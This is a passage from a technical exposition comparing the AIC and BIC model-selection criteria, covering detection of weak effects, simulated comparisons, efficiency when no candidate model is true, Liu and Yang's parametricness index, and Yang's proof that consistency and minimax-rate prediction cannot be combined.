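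Consistency also does not single out log n as the right penalty. A penalty ten times as large or a tenth of the size would be consistent too. At n = 150, the larger penalty would require a drop of 50 and would exclude x1 despite its real effect. The smaller one would require a drop of only 0.5, and a needless variable would pass it 48% of the time. An analyst with 150 observations therefore needs another reason to prefer BIC to these alternatives, such as the prior it implies.

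The calculations above also assumed that no criterion misses a real effect, but this can happen when samples are small or noisy. When Lu tripled the standard deviation of the noise in the eight-predictor simulation, BIC's success rate at n = 40 fell from 68% to 46%, partly because it now left out real predictors. AIC did worse, at 30%. Broersen and de Waele estimate that a true coefficient must exceed four or five standard errors before a criterion practically never misses it.

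They even call the preference for consistent criteria purely theoretical, since an analyst always has a finite number of observations. Lu's simulations suggest that this is too dismissive, because BIC's advantage was already large with 40 observations when the true model was simple and its effects were strong. But an analyst cannot tell from the data alone whether those conditions hold. Shibata thought consistency worth discussing only for systems already known to be simple, and only if some candidate describes the system exactly. Findley (1991), in *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC*, also objected to writers who treated consistency as proof that BIC is superior to AIC. He considered arguments that assume a correct model somewhat remote from the situation of practicing statisticians, and he constructed cases in which both candidates are wrong and BIC's preference for the smaller one makes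 predictions worse.

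## When the true model has many or weak effects

BIC's strict threshold does no harm when every real effect is strong. But the estimate of a weak effect may fall short of the threshold, and BIC then underfits by leaving the effect out. AIC also underfits, but less often. When there are more real effects, each criterion has more chances to miss one and fewer needless parameters to include by mistake. Complexity therefore favors AIC over BIC, but how much depends on the strength of the effects and the amount of data.

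### How often each criterion finds a real effect

If the candidate predictors are independent and each effect is measured in standard errors of its estimate, the threshold for including a predictor is 1.41 under AIC, as before, and √(log n) under BIC, which is 2.15 at n = 100. On this scale, estimates vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, so an effect whose true size exceeds the threshold can still have an estimate below it in a given sample.

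AIC detects an effect of 3 standard errors in about 94% of samples, missing it only when chance lowers the estimate by more than 1.59 standard errors. BIC detects it in about 80%, because a shortfall of 0.85 standard errors is enough for a miss. For an effect of 2 standard errors, the detection rates fall to 72% for AIC and 44% for BIC. BIC's rate is below half because the true effect is smaller than its threshold.

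More data reduce the problem, because standard errors shrink much faster than BIC's threshold rises. An effect of 0.3 means that a change of one standard deviation in the predictor shifts the response by 0.3 standard deviations of the noise. Detecting it in 90% of samples requires 81 observations with AIC and 136 with BIC.

### Ten candidate predictors

Now let n = 100, with ten independent candidates. Of these, m have real effects of size 3, and the other 10 − m have none. A criterion recovers the true model exactly if it includes all the real predictors and excludes all the needless ones. Since the predictors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

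P(AIC is exactly right) = 0.944^m × 0.843^(10−m)

P(BIC is exactly right) = 0.803^m × 0.968^(10−m)

Replacing one needless predictor with a real one multiplies AIC's chance of selecting the true model by 1.12 and BIC's by 0.83. The table shows the resulting chances and the average number of errors of the type each criterion tends to make.

| Real effects (m) | AIC exactly right | BIC exactly right | Needless predictors AIC includes | Real predictors BIC misses |
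|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 25% | 41% | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 28% | 34% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 32% | 28% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 40% | 20% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 50% | 14% | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The lead changes between m = 4 and m = 5, whether the criteria are scored on exact matches or on a less demanding measure, the average number of mistakes of both kinds. For effects of this size and 100 observations, AIC leads whenever more than about 46% of the candidates are real, however long the list is.

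AIC does well at m = 9 partly because it can add only one unnecessary predictor. *Bayesian Model Selection for Misspecified Models in Linear Regression* (2017) describes a related effect in simulations where the true number of parameters ran from 1 to 32. Success rates rose near both ends of the range, where the true model had fewer alternatives.

At m = 5 both criteria fail in more than two-thirds of samples, and even the best fixed threshold would succeed in only 38%. In about 36% of samples, some needless predictor has a larger estimate than some real one, so no threshold can separate the two groups.

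When the goal is prediction, AIC overtakes BIC at a smaller m. In the same units as before (the noise variance divided by n), omitting an effect of size 3 adds 9, the square of its size, to the error, and a predictor that is always in the model adds 1. At m = 1, the average error is 6.4 under AIC and 4.2 under BIC. AIC predicts better from m = 3, and at m = 9 the errors are 12.0 under AIC and 21.2 under BIC. Keeping all ten predictors gives an error of 10 whatever m is, so from m = 7 an analyst would predict better by not selecting at all.

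*A Variant of AIC based on the Bayesian Marginal Likelihood* (2015) also found, in simulations of prediction error, that BIC performed well when the true model was small and AIC when it was large. With two real predictors and 50 observations, AIC had lower error than BIC at the weakest signal (0.213 against BIC's 0.224), but BIC did better at the two stronger ones.

### Effect size and sample size move the crossover

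The better-performing criterion changes at m = 5 only when the effects have size 3 and there are 100 observations. The next table keeps n = 100 and varies the effect size.

| Size of each real effect | AIC finds it | BIC finds it | AIC leads from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 13% | m = 2 |
| 2 | 72% | 44% | m = 3 |
| 3 | 94% | 80% | m = 5 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 97% | m = 9 |
| 5 | 99.98% | 99.8% | m = 10 |

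With effects of size 5, BIC recovers the true model more often than AIC even when nine of the ten predictors are real. When all ten are real (m = 10), AIC always leads because there are no irrelevant predictors to include. With effects of size 1, AIC leads even when only two predictors are real, but it recovers the true model in only 3% of samples, compared with 1% for BIC.

The better criterion can also change with sample size, even when the complexity of the true model stays the same. Suppose nine predictors each have an effect of 0.3 noise standard deviations, which is size 3 at n = 100. At that sample size, AIC recovers the true model in 50% of samples and BIC in 14%. With 200 observations the rates are 83% and 77%, and with 400 they are 84% and 98%.

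More data favor BIC only if the effects stay the same size. Researchers may instead use larger samples to look for weaker effects, so that each effect is always about three standard errors in size. In that case, AIC detects each effect 94% of the time at any sample size, while BIC's rate falls from 80% at n = 100 to 49% at n = 10,000. BIC then does better when there are two or fewer real effects, and AIC does better when there are three or more.

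Real effects also differ in strength. Suppose that five of the ten predictors are needless and the other five have effects of sizes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, again with n = 100. Both criteria make about 1.8 mistakes on average, but AIC misses 1.0 real predictors and includes 0.8 needless ones, while BIC misses 1.7 and includes 0.2. Which result is better depends on whether missing a real predictor or including a needless one does more harm.

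### Which threshold would be best

If an analyst knew how many effects were real and how large they were, the best threshold would follow from a formula. Butucea, Ndaoud and colleagues (2015), in *Variable selection with Hamming loss*, studied rules that judge each predictor by its own estimate. They looked for the rule with the smallest expected number of mistakes in the worst case, counting a missed effect and a false one equally. For effects known to be positive, it includes a predictor if its estimate exceeds

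t = a/2 + (σ²/a) × log(d/s − 1)

Here a is the smallest size a real effect can have, σ is the standard error, d is the number of candidates and s is the number of real effects. The first term is halfway between zero and a. The second raises the threshold when fewer than half of the candidates are real, and is zero when exactly half are. Butucea and colleagues proved that no rule of this kind does better when at most half of the candidates are real.

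In the ten-predictor example an effect can be positive or negative, so a predictor with no real effect can pass the threshold in either direction. This raises the best threshold by about 0.23 standard errors, to 2.46 with one real effect, 1.87 with four, 1.73 with five and 1.00 with nine. The midpoint between AIC's threshold and BIC's is 1.78, so the best threshold is closer to BIC's with four real effects and closer to AIC's with five, which is where the better criterion changes from BIC to AIC.

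The formula also gives the proportion of real effects at which a given threshold is best. For effects of size 3 and 100 observations, AIC's threshold is best if about 72% of the candidates are real, and BIC's if about 22% are. An analyst who applies either criterion in this setting is behaving as though the corresponding proportion were true. Similarly, George and Foster's *Calibration and Empirical Bayes Variable Selection* shows that criteria with fixed penalties, including AIC and BIC, select the most probable model under particular settings of a prior, which the analyst adopts without stating them.

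### Simulated regressions with half the predictors real

The worked example assumes exactly normal estimates and independent predictors, but it describes some less tidy simulations well. *Law of the Iterated Logarithm and Model Selection Consistency for GLMs* (2019) simulated a probit regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, with 100 observations, three real predictors and three needless ones. Over 500 runs the results were:

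| | Exactly right | Overfitted | Underfitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 54% | 42% | 4% |
| BIC | 71% | 8% | 21% |

The calculation reproduces both underfitting rates when the effects are about 3.6 standard errors in size. At that size, it predicts success rates of 57% for AIC and 72% for BIC, close to those observed. It also implies that BIC would succeed more often than AIC until about 70% of the candidates were real.

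*What is in the model?* covered a much wider range of conditions. In one set of simulations three of six predictors had real effects, and in another 25 of 50 did. Each of those predictors had a coefficient of 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 2.5, 4 or 10, which made the effects large, medium or small by the usual conventions. Sample sizes ran from 50 to 6,400, with 100 datasets for each combination. The paper compared all 64 possible models in the smaller problem. The larger problem had about 10¹⁵ possible models, so the paper searched them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters promising models.

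With six independent candidates, BIC's success rate approached 100% at 100 to 200 observations for large effects, 400 to 800 for medium ones and 1,600 to 3,200 for small ones. The effects were 4 to 7 standard errors in size at those sample sizes, which fits Broersen and de Waele's earlier estimate that a criterion practically never misses an effect above four or five standard errors.

AIC's success rate levelled off at about 69%. The calculation gives 60% for three needless predictors, but with only 100 datasets per setting, the highest observed rates can be that far above the true rate by chance. The proportion of AIC's selected predictors that were needless was closer to the theory. It settled at about 10% in the smaller problem and 13% in the larger, compared with calculated values of 11% and 13%. AIC almost never found the true model in the larger problem, because it should exclude all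 25 needless predictors in only 1.4% of samples.

BIC needed far more data in the larger problem, mostly to avoid overfitting rather than to detect real effects. When the effects were large, it found all 25 with about 200 observations but needed about 3,200 to approach its best rate of exact recovery. By the calculation, BIC excludes all 25 unnecessary predictors in 58% of samples at n = 200 and in 89% at n = 3,200.

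The authors recommend BIC for identifying the variables at work. That advice suits samples large enough to make the effects strong, but some of the conditions in their own design don't meet that requirement. With small effects and 400 observations, each effect was only two standard errors. In the six-predictor problem, the calculated chance of recovering the true model is then 22% for AIC and 3% for BIC. BIC would still include fewer needless predictors, which the authors value most because they want findings that other studies can replicate.

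Correlation between predictors turns strong effects into weak ones, because the data then contain less information about the separate effect of each predictor. If all six have correlations of 0.9 with one another, the standard errors are 2.9 times as large as with independent predictors, so an effect of size 3 becomes one of about size 1. In these simulations both criteria needed the largest samples at that correlation. *Statistical Methods and Computing for Big Data* (2015) found that correlation can also change which criterion does better. BIC did better with independent predictors, even in small samples, but AIC was more reliable when the predictors were highly dependent and the sample was small.

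### When BIC is slow because it overfits

A complex truth doesn't always make BIC underfit, though the worked example might suggest it does. In *Principled model selection for stochastic dynamics*, Gerardos and Ronceray (2025) found a different problem when they tried to recover equations of motion from simulated trajectories subject to random forces. Each criterion had to select the terms in the true equations from a library of possible terms, such as powers and products of the variables. Gerardos describes the same four test systems at greater length in his thesis, *Model selection for stochastic dynamics*. The last column below gives the chance that AIC excludes every needless term, calculated as though the terms were independent.

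| System | Real terms | Terms in the library | AIC excludes all needless terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system (three variables, chaotic) | 7 | 30 | 2% |
| Linear system with ten variables | 19 | 110 | less than 0.001% |
| Seven interacting species | 32 | 56 | 1.6% |
| Two reacting and diffusing chemicals | 7 | 78 | less than 0.001% |

As expected from these figures, AIC failed to identify the exact equations however long the trajectories were. The ecological system is the most instructive case because more than half of its terms are real. In the ten-predictor example, a share that large was enough to put AIC ahead for effects of size 3. Effects are much stronger on a long trajectory, so AIC's lighter penalty helps little, and AIC still has to exclude 24 unnecessary terms.

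BIC approached the true equations slowly as trajectories lengthened. Its penalty in these tests was the logarithm of the trajectory's duration, because information about the forces accumulates with time rather than with the number of recorded points. This penalty is small on short trajectories, and below about 7.4 time units it is smaller than AIC's. BIC therefore kept selecting slightly oversized models until the trajectories were long. By the calculation, it would need a duration of about 3,000 to exclude all 23 unnecessary terms of the Lorenz system with 90% probability, and nearly 40,000 to exclude all 91 unnecessary terms of the linear system. In the chemical system, BIC did not reach high accuracy at any simulated duration.

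The paper also tested a stricter criterion of its own, whose penalty depends on the size of the library. This criterion generally reached the true equations with less data than BIC. But for the Lorenz system it includes a term only if the estimate is at least about 4.5 standard errors from zero, so it underfits on short trajectories. At intermediate durations, BIC was more likely to find the true equations of both the Lorenz system and the ecological one. BIC was the more lenient criterion in this comparison, and it had the same advantage over the stricter one that AIC has over BIC when effects are weak.

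On the shortest trajectories, no criterion that penalizes only the number of terms could have picked out the true model. Gerardos and Ronceray counted how often a wrong model with the same number of terms as the true one fitted the data better. Such a criterion penalizes both models equally, so the wrong one always scores better. This explained most of the failures of their own criterion.

### Small samples and rival equations

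Ecologists often have few observations and must choose between equations of different forms, not between subsets of one list of predictors. *Incorporating Parameter Estimability Into Model Selection* (2019) compared 25 criteria under such conditions, using three sets of candidates:

- linear regressions in which the true model had five of seven possible predictors, with 20, 50 or 100 observations
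- six equations for how a population's growth depends on its density, with 25, 50 or 100 observations and parameters fitted to 391 real population records
- nine equations for how barley yield depends on the density of crop and weeds, with 25, 50 or 125 observations

Across all conditions, AICc (the small-sample version of AIC) selected the data-generating model in an average of 32.1% of cases and BIC in 31.0%. The best of the 25 criteria reached only 33.1%. AICc did better in the linear regressions and BIC in both sets of nonlinear equations. The authors connect this with a guideline by the ecologists Kenneth Burnham and David Anderson, who expect AIC to perform better when there are many small effects and BIC when there are a few large ones.

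The linear result agrees with the worked example, where AIC also leads if five of seven predictors are real and each has an effect of size 3. The example doesn't cover the nonlinear results, where rival equations can have equal numbers of parameters and both criteria then select the one that fits better. The overall averages were nearly tied partly because AICc was the stricter criterion in the smallest samples. With 20 observations, adding a sixth predictor to the regression raises the penalty by 4.9 points under AICc and 3.0 under BIC.

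The same paper shows how the design of a simulation can decide its result. It notes that two earlier studies of linear regression included no candidate larger than the true model, so a more lenient criterion carried no risk of overfitting. A simulation with one strong effect among many irrelevant predictors would favor BIC just as unfairly.

*Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* found larger differences between the criteria. The paper examines whether a person's progress with practice follows one smooth curve or several pieces joined together, and it first tested the criteria on simulated curves. AIC had a false-positive rate of 52%, reporting several pieces where there was one, and a false-negative rate of 5%. BIC had no false positives but missed 48% of the curves that had several pieces. AIC had the lower overall error rate, 56% against 65%, and predicted better. Its false-positive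 rate is far above the 15.7% for a single needless parameter, probably because the analyst can place a break wherever chance makes one look likely.

Even AIC, despite its leniency, can miss very weak effects. *Model Selection in High-Dimensional Misspecified Models* (2014) simulated regressions with at least 200 candidate predictors, of which five had strong effects and five had very weak ones. All the criteria it compared, including AIC, tended to miss all five weak predictors, so the paper judged the criteria only on the strong ones.

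Some researchers run simulations to choose a criterion for their own problem. In *The topology of large Open Connectome networks for the human brain*, Gastner and Ódor (2015) wanted to describe how the number of connections varies between points in brain networks with up to a million points. For a million points, the BIC penalty is 13.8 per parameter, while the AICc penalty is about 2. They generated artificial data from distributions like those they planned to fit, and used AICc because it came close to the true number of parameters while BIC selected too few. Their models could give each of the lowest connection counts its own probability, so a good description might need many parameters that each improve the fit only slightly.

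The ecological comparison advises against tailoring a simulation to every study, because each field would end up with its own methods. It recommends choosing a criterion that suits the scientist's aims and has performed well under many conditions. But average performance can be a poor guide to a particular problem. The comparison's near-tie between AICc and BIC, for example, came from combining cases where AICc did better with cases where BIC did. A tailored simulation avoids that averaging, but its designer has to decide how many effects are real and how strong they are, which is largely what the analysis was meant to find out.

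## When no candidate is exactly true

Some processes have more effects than any finite model can include. Suppose a response follows the curve eˣ plus random noise, and an analyst who does not know this fits a straight line, then a quadratic, then a cubic, and so on. Zhang and colleagues use this as an example of a list without a correct model. No polynomial equals eˣ, but each added power brings the approximation closer. Since no candidate is true, consistency cannot be the standard. The analyst can still ask which polynomial predicts best, and the answer depends on the amount of data.

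Statisticians call the situation nonparametric when no candidate describes the truth exactly but larger ones come ever closer. The name is a little misleading, because every candidate has parameters. In the parametric situation, at least one candidate contains the process that generated the data.

### The best degree for an exponential curve

Suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. As before, a term improves predictions once its effect exceeds one standard error. The table gives the sample size at which each power of x begins to improve predictions, and the sample size at which the average drop in deviance from adding it reaches BIC's threshold.

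| Degree added | Improves predictions from | Average drop reaches log n at |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 observations | 160 |
| 3 | 1,400 | 11,800 |
| 4 | 91,000 | 1.2 million |
| 5 | 9.1 million | 160 million |

AIC's threshold matches the break-even point for prediction, so the second column gives the amount of data needed to reach either one. BIC needs 4 times as much data as AIC for the quadratic term and 18 times as much for the fifth-power term.

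With 10,000 observations, the cubic's average error (excluding the noise in new data) is 0.00041 and the quadratic's is 0.00102. AIC selects the cubic over the quadratic in 89% of samples, and BIC does so in 36%.

### How the best size grows with the sample

The exponential curve is unusually smooth, so a few powers go a long way. Rougher curves need many more terms. Suppose that the squared bias left after fitting the first k terms is Ck^(−2s), where C is a constant and s measures smoothness, roughly the number of times one can differentiate the curve before it becomes irregular. Each coefficient adds σ²/n to the estimation variance, where σ² is the noise variance. The prediction error is then

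error(k) = Ck^(−2s) + σ²k/n

The first term falls with k and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where the derivative is zero, which gives

best k = (2sCn/σ²)^(1/(2s+1))

The number of terms in the best model therefore grows like n^(1/(2s+1)), and the model's error shrinks like n^(−2s/(2s+1)). With s = 1 and a thousand times as much data, the best model has ten times as many terms and a hundredth of the error. When the candidates include a fixed true model, the error shrinks faster, like 1/n.

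For many classes of curves, this is the minimax rate, the fastest rate at which the worst-case error over a class of possible truths can shrink. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) gives an example with s = 1, in which a histogram is used to estimate a probability density. If the density has a bounded slope, the best number of bins grows like n^(1/3) and the minimax rate is n^(−2/3), both matching the formulas.

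An analyst could achieve that rate by using about n^(1/3) bins, without looking at the data. But this rule keeps adding bins as n grows, even if the density is flat and one bin would do. It is also less accurate than it could be when the density is smoother than assumed. Since s and C are usually unknown, a criterion has to select the right size from the data.

### What the log n costs

The average scores show which size each criterion aims for. Suppose the noise variance is known. Apart from a constant, the deviance of a model with k terms is on average n × bias²/σ² − k, because each fitted coefficient absorbs some noise and lowers the deviance by 1. Adding the penalties gives

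average AIC = n × bias²/σ² + k

average BIC = n × bias²/σ² + (log n − 1)k

The first line is the prediction error multiplied by n/σ², so the average AIC is lowest at the best size. The average BIC is lowest at the size that would minimize the error if each coefficient added (log n − 1)/n to it instead of 1/n. For large n, (log n − 1)/n is close to (log n)/n.

BIC selects a model that is smaller than the best one by a factor of (log n − 1)^(1/(2s+1)). Its squared bias is larger by a factor of (log n − 1)^(2s/(2s+1)), so in large samples its error is larger than the minimum by a factor that grows as a power of log n. The table shows the results for s = 1 and C = σ² = 1.

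| | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of terms | 13 | 126 |
| Number with the lowest average BIC | 7 | 54 |
| Error of the best model | 0.0189 | 0.000189 |
| Error of BIC's model | 0.0274 | 0.000397 |
| Ratio of the two errors | 1.45 | 2.10 |

With a million observations, BIC's model predicts about as well as the best model would with 330,000. The ratio grows without limit, but slowly, reaching only about 3.2 at a trillion observations. For prediction, using BIC here is like discarding much of the data, though the predictions still improve steadily as the sample grows.

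The same loss appears in the histogram problem. Van Erven and colleagues consider Bayesian model averaging, which combines the predictions of all the histograms, weighted by their probabilities given the data. An earlier theorem suggests that its error exceeds the minimax rate by a factor of (log n)^(2/3), with the same exponent that the calculation gives for s = 1. Van Erven and colleagues have not formally proved this, but Bayesian averaging also did worse than the best available method in their experiments. They expect that selecting the single most probable model would do no better.

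They attribute this to the marginal likelihood, which counts a model's early predictions as well as its later ones. When a larger histogram starts to predict better, its earlier predictions have left it with a lower total score, so Bayesian methods keep favoring the smaller histogram until the larger one catches up. If the best size keeps growing, this delay recurs with each increase.

### Shibata's efficiency theorem

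AIC can still choose badly when its average score is lowest for the best candidate, because the score from any one sample includes chance variation. Shibata (1981), in *An Optimal Selection of Regression Variables*, showed that in regression this variation stops mattering as the sample grows. AIC is therefore efficient in this setting, meaning that in large samples the model it selects predicts about as well as the best candidate.

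The theorem has two main conditions, which Shibata restated in his 1989 review:

- The average response depends on infinitely many regression parameters, so every candidate omits something.
- The errors follow the distribution that the models assume, which is the normal distribution.

The list of candidates must also grow with the sample, or the analyst would run out of larger models. Shibata found that, under these conditions, AIC's penalty of 2 is the only fixed penalty per parameter that is always efficient. If the errors have a different distribution, AIC may lose this efficiency, and statisticians have developed criteria that correct for that kind of misspecification.

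AIC's choice of model size still varies randomly around the best one, but these mistakes come to add relatively little error. In the example with a million observations, the best model has 126 terms. A model with 100 terms has an error only 6% higher, and one with 150 terms only 3% higher. But when a small model is true, AIC's superfluous parameters still increase the error by a substantial proportion, however large the sample. Shibata's proof for time series relies on a similar fact. The estimation error of a model with k terms behaves like a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom, so as k grows, its random variation becomes small compared with its average.

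That time-series version concerns forecasts from past values when the true process depends on infinitely many of them. Shibata first assumed normally distributed shocks, but notes that the result also holds for other distributions if the influence of distant values fades fast enough and extreme shocks are rare enough. Masanobu Taniguchi extended the result to models that also include past shocks.

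*Asymptotic Optimality for Cp, CL, Cross-Validation and Generalized Cross-Validation* (Li, 1987) gives conditions under which several other ways of choosing an estimate are efficient. These include Mallows' Cp, a close relative of AIC for regression, and cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of the fitting. Li's results also apply to methods such as nearest-neighbor regression, which predicts a response by averaging the responses observed at similar values of x.

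Shao (1997), in *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection*, covered both situations in one theory and sorted selection methods into three classes. In large samples, the first class, which includes BIC, works well if some correct model of fixed size exists, and the second, which includes AIC, works well if none does. The third class is a compromise between them.

The ranking of the criteria therefore reverses when every candidate is wrong and larger ones keep improving. AIC is efficient in this case, whereas BIC, as shown earlier, is efficient when a small candidate is true. Bardet and colleagues assume a true candidate in their theorem for time series, but they also say that a real process with infinitely many parameters is often more plausible. If they are right, BIC's advantage in their theorem depends on an assumption that is often false.

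### Finite processes that look infinite

Whether the true curve has finitely or infinitely many terms can make little difference to which model is best. If we set every term after the first 200 to zero in the s = 1 example, there is a true model, and BIC will find it in a large enough sample. But removing those terms lowers the squared bias of every model with up to 200 terms by the same amount, so it does not change how those models rank. The best size is still 13 terms with 1,000 observations and 126 with a million, and the average BIC is still lowest at 7 and 54 terms.

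The true model becomes the best predictor only when the sample reaches about 4 million observations. BIC would need about 72 million to detect the 200th term in even half of samples. Below a few million, knowing that the process is finite would not help the analyst choose. A disease influenced by hundreds of genes, most with tiny effects, could behave like this at every sample size researchers can afford.

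In other cases, one candidate does stand out. With 1,000 observations of the exponential curve, the quadratic term has an effect of 5.1 standard errors and the cubic term an effect of 0.8. The quadratic model stands out as clearly as a true model would, so BIC is a good choice even though the true curve has infinitely many terms. At 10,000 observations, the cubic effect is 2.7 standard errors, which is too large to ignore but too small for BIC to detect reliably. At 40,000, the cubic effect is 5.3 standard errors and the next term's is still only 0.7, so the cubic model stands out.

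Liu and Yang (2011), in *Parametric or nonparametric?*, call a problem "practically parametric" if one model stands out at sample sizes near the current one, and "practically nonparametric" if several do about equally well. The exponential curve, for example, alternates between the two as data accumulate. Zhang and colleagues use this distinction to argue that nature's complexity does not settle the choice in favor of AIC, as is commonly claimed in ecology and biology. Even if nature is too complicated for any candidate to be true, a few strong effects can still dominate at the current sample size.

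Liu and Yang also object to treating the infinite model as the realistic one. They argue that finite and infinite models are both simplified descriptions, and that someone who accepts one has little ground for rejecting the other. They cite a Chinese idiom about a soldier who retreats fifty paces and mocks one who retreats a hundred.

### Measuring which situation applies

Liu and Yang proposed a way to estimate from the data which of the two situations applies. Their parametricness index rests on the idea that removing a term from a true model does serious damage, while removing the least important term from one of many approximations changes little. The analyst computes it in three steps:

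1. Select a model with BIC or another criterion that would be consistent if a candidate were true.
2. For that model, and for each model on the list with one term fewer, compute a score: the sum of squared residuals, plus σ̂² log n for each coefficient, minus nσ̂². Here σ̂² is the noise variance estimated from the selected model.
3. Divide the lowest score among the smaller models by the score of the selected model.

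If the selected model has only one coefficient, the index is set equal to n. Otherwise, the ratio simplifies to

index = 1 + (t² − log n) / (r(log n − 1))

where r is the number of coefficients in the selected model and t is the t-statistic of its weakest removable term. The index is near 1 if that term only just passes BIC's threshold, and large if the term passes easily. A large model needs a stronger weakest term to reach the same index.

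Liu and Yang proved that, under suitable conditions, the index grows without limit in the parametric situation and tends to 1 in the nonparametric one, so any cutoff above 1 will separate the two in a large enough sample. For realistic sample sizes, they used simulations to choose cutoffs of 1.6 for candidates in a fixed order and 1.2 for predictors in any combination. The index favors BIC when it is above the cutoff and AIC when it is below.

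One test used BIC to choose among polynomials of degree 1 to 30. When the truth was a sine wave, which no polynomial matches exactly, the median index was 1.12, and at least 90% of the values were below the cutoff. When the truth was a fourth-degree polynomial, the median was 1.89, but at least a fifth of the values were still below the cutoff. The index therefore classified the sine wave correctly more often than the polynomial.

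In another pair of simulations, the true function was a cubic polynomial plus a sine wave, so no candidate was correct. When the wave was weak, BIC nearly always selected the cubic, and the median index was 3.51. When the wave was three times as strong, BIC typically selected a polynomial of degree 16, and the median index fell to 1.14. The index thus depended on what could be detected at that sample size, as Liu and Yang intended.

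They also simulated regressions with 200 observations and compared all subsets of the predictors.

| Predictors with real effects | BIC finds the true model | Median index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 | 82% | 1.51 |
| 3 of 13 | 51% | 1.23 |
| 5 of 13 | 43% | 1.15 |
| 8 of 8 | 12% | 1.05 |

In the last row, a true model exists and contains every predictor, but each effect is only a little over three standard errors, so BIC usually leaves out at least one predictor. The index is low, which correctly indicates that the selected model shouldn't be trusted. The 95% confidence intervals computed from that model contained the true value only about 65% of the time. When the index was high, as in the first row, the intervals were quite reliable.

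A rule that used BIC when the index exceeded 1.2, and AIC otherwise, predicted nearly as well as the better criterion in each case. In theory, the rule is efficient in both situations, although another theorem shows that no method can be consistent and also achieve the minimax rate. On real data, the index was mostly above 1.2 for subsamples of an ozone data set with 10 predictors, and below 1.2 for Boston housing data with 13.

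The index is misleading for the exponential curve. With 10,000 observations, BIC selects the quadratic in about two-thirds of samples, and the index is then about 11, far above the cutoff. The cubic has less than half the quadratic's error, but the index doesn't reflect this because it compares the selected model only with smaller ones. Liu and Yang recognized that the basic version of the index can fail when the effects of successive terms shrink this fast. They proposed adding a further quantity to both scores, but recommended leaving it out in ordinary use, where they expected the two situations to be easier to tell apart.

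Their results cover only linear models with normal errors, and they warn that other cutoffs may suit highly correlated predictors or lists nearly as long as the sample. A low index is a good reason to distrust the selected model. A high index shows that every term in the model is needed, but the model may still be missing others.

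## Whether one criterion can do both jobs

BIC finds a small true model and predicts well with it, while AIC predicts well when every candidate model omits part of the truth. An analyst who doesn't know which situation applies would like one criterion with both strengths. Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that these strengths can't be fully combined in regression, because no consistent selection method also attains the minimax rate for estimating the regression function.

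*Understanding the Literature on Model Selection and Model Combination* (Yang, 2008) notes that AIC does attain that rate, whether or not one of the candidate models is true. The theorem also covers data-dependent penalties, which had seemed a promising way to combine the two strengths. Bayesian model averaging, which avoids choosing a single model, also fails to attain the rate.

### One doubtful coefficient

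The conflict arises even with only two nested models. The smaller model fixes one coefficient at zero, and the larger one estimates it. As before, a criterion keeps the estimate if it is more than t standard errors from zero and otherwise sets the coefficient to zero.

Suppose we measure the error in squared standard errors, so that always estimating the coefficient gives an average error of 1. A squared standard error shrinks like 1/n, which is also the minimax rate for this problem. A rule therefore attains the minimax rate if its worst error, in these units, stays bounded as n grows. A consistent rule fails this test for the following reasons:

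1. Consistency requires t to grow without limit, as BIC's threshold of √(log n) does.
2. Now let the true coefficient be t/2 standard errors. The rule keeps it only if chance raises the estimate by another t/2, which becomes ever rarer as t grows.
3. Dropping the coefficient costs the square of its size, t²/4, and this also grows without limit.

The table shows the results for AIC and BIC. The worst error occurs for a coefficient near the threshold, not exactly halfway to it.

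| Rule | Threshold t | Error if the coefficient is zero | Chance of dropping a coefficient of t/2 | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC, any n | 1.41 | 0.57 | 74% | 1.65 |
| BIC, n = 100 | 2.15 | 0.20 | 86% | 2.82 |
| BIC, n = 10,000 | 3.03 | 0.03 | 94% | 5.16 |
| BIC, n = 1,000,000 | 3.72 | 0.003 | 97% | 7.71 |

AIC also drops most coefficients at half its threshold, but they are only 0.71 standard errors in size, so each omission costs just 0.5.

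BIC's worst error still shrinks in absolute terms, because the unit shrinks faster than the numbers in the last column grow. With a million observations, BIC at its worst is about as accurate as always estimating the coefficient from 130,000 observations. This wastes a lot of data, but only when the coefficient is close to the threshold.

### Why a cleverer rule cannot escape

A more elaborate method than a threshold cannot avoid the problem either. Yang proves this using a classical result on hypothesis tests, and Song (2020) goes through the proof in *The AIC-BIC dilemma*. Among all selection methods with the same probability of including the coefficient when it is zero, a simple one-sided threshold is the most likely to include a positive coefficient, whatever its size. Any other method with that probability therefore misses the coefficient in step 2 at least as often. The general theorem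 requires little more than two nested models among the candidates.

Yang also shows that if the probability of wrongly including the coefficient falls like q, the worst-case error is at least of order (−log q)/n. Because of the logarithm, a much smaller q raises this bound only moderately. For example, cutting the false-inclusion rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the required drop in deviance from 6.6 to 10.8.

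A criterion that is only just consistent has a much smaller worst error than BIC. For the Hannan-Quinn criterion with c just above 1, the worst error is 2.1 at n = 100, 2.7 at n = 10,000 and 3.1 at n = 1,000,000. However, this criterion overfits more often than BIC.

Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, proved a related result for sparse estimators, which set truly zero coefficients to exactly zero with a probability that tends to one as the sample size n grows. Estimating the model that BIC selects is one example, but some sparse estimators never compare models explicitly. They showed that the worst-case error of every sparse estimator, multiplied by n, grows without limit.

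Their proof starts with the case where every true coefficient is zero, so a sparse estimator almost always returns zeros in large samples. If one coefficient is instead five standard errors from zero, the data still overlap enough with the first case that, as the sample grows, anything almost certain in the first case becomes almost certain in the second. The estimator therefore almost always returns zeros there too, so its squared error is 25 in units of the squared standard error. The argument does not depend on a threshold and works for any number in place of five, so the worst-case squared error in these units has no bound.

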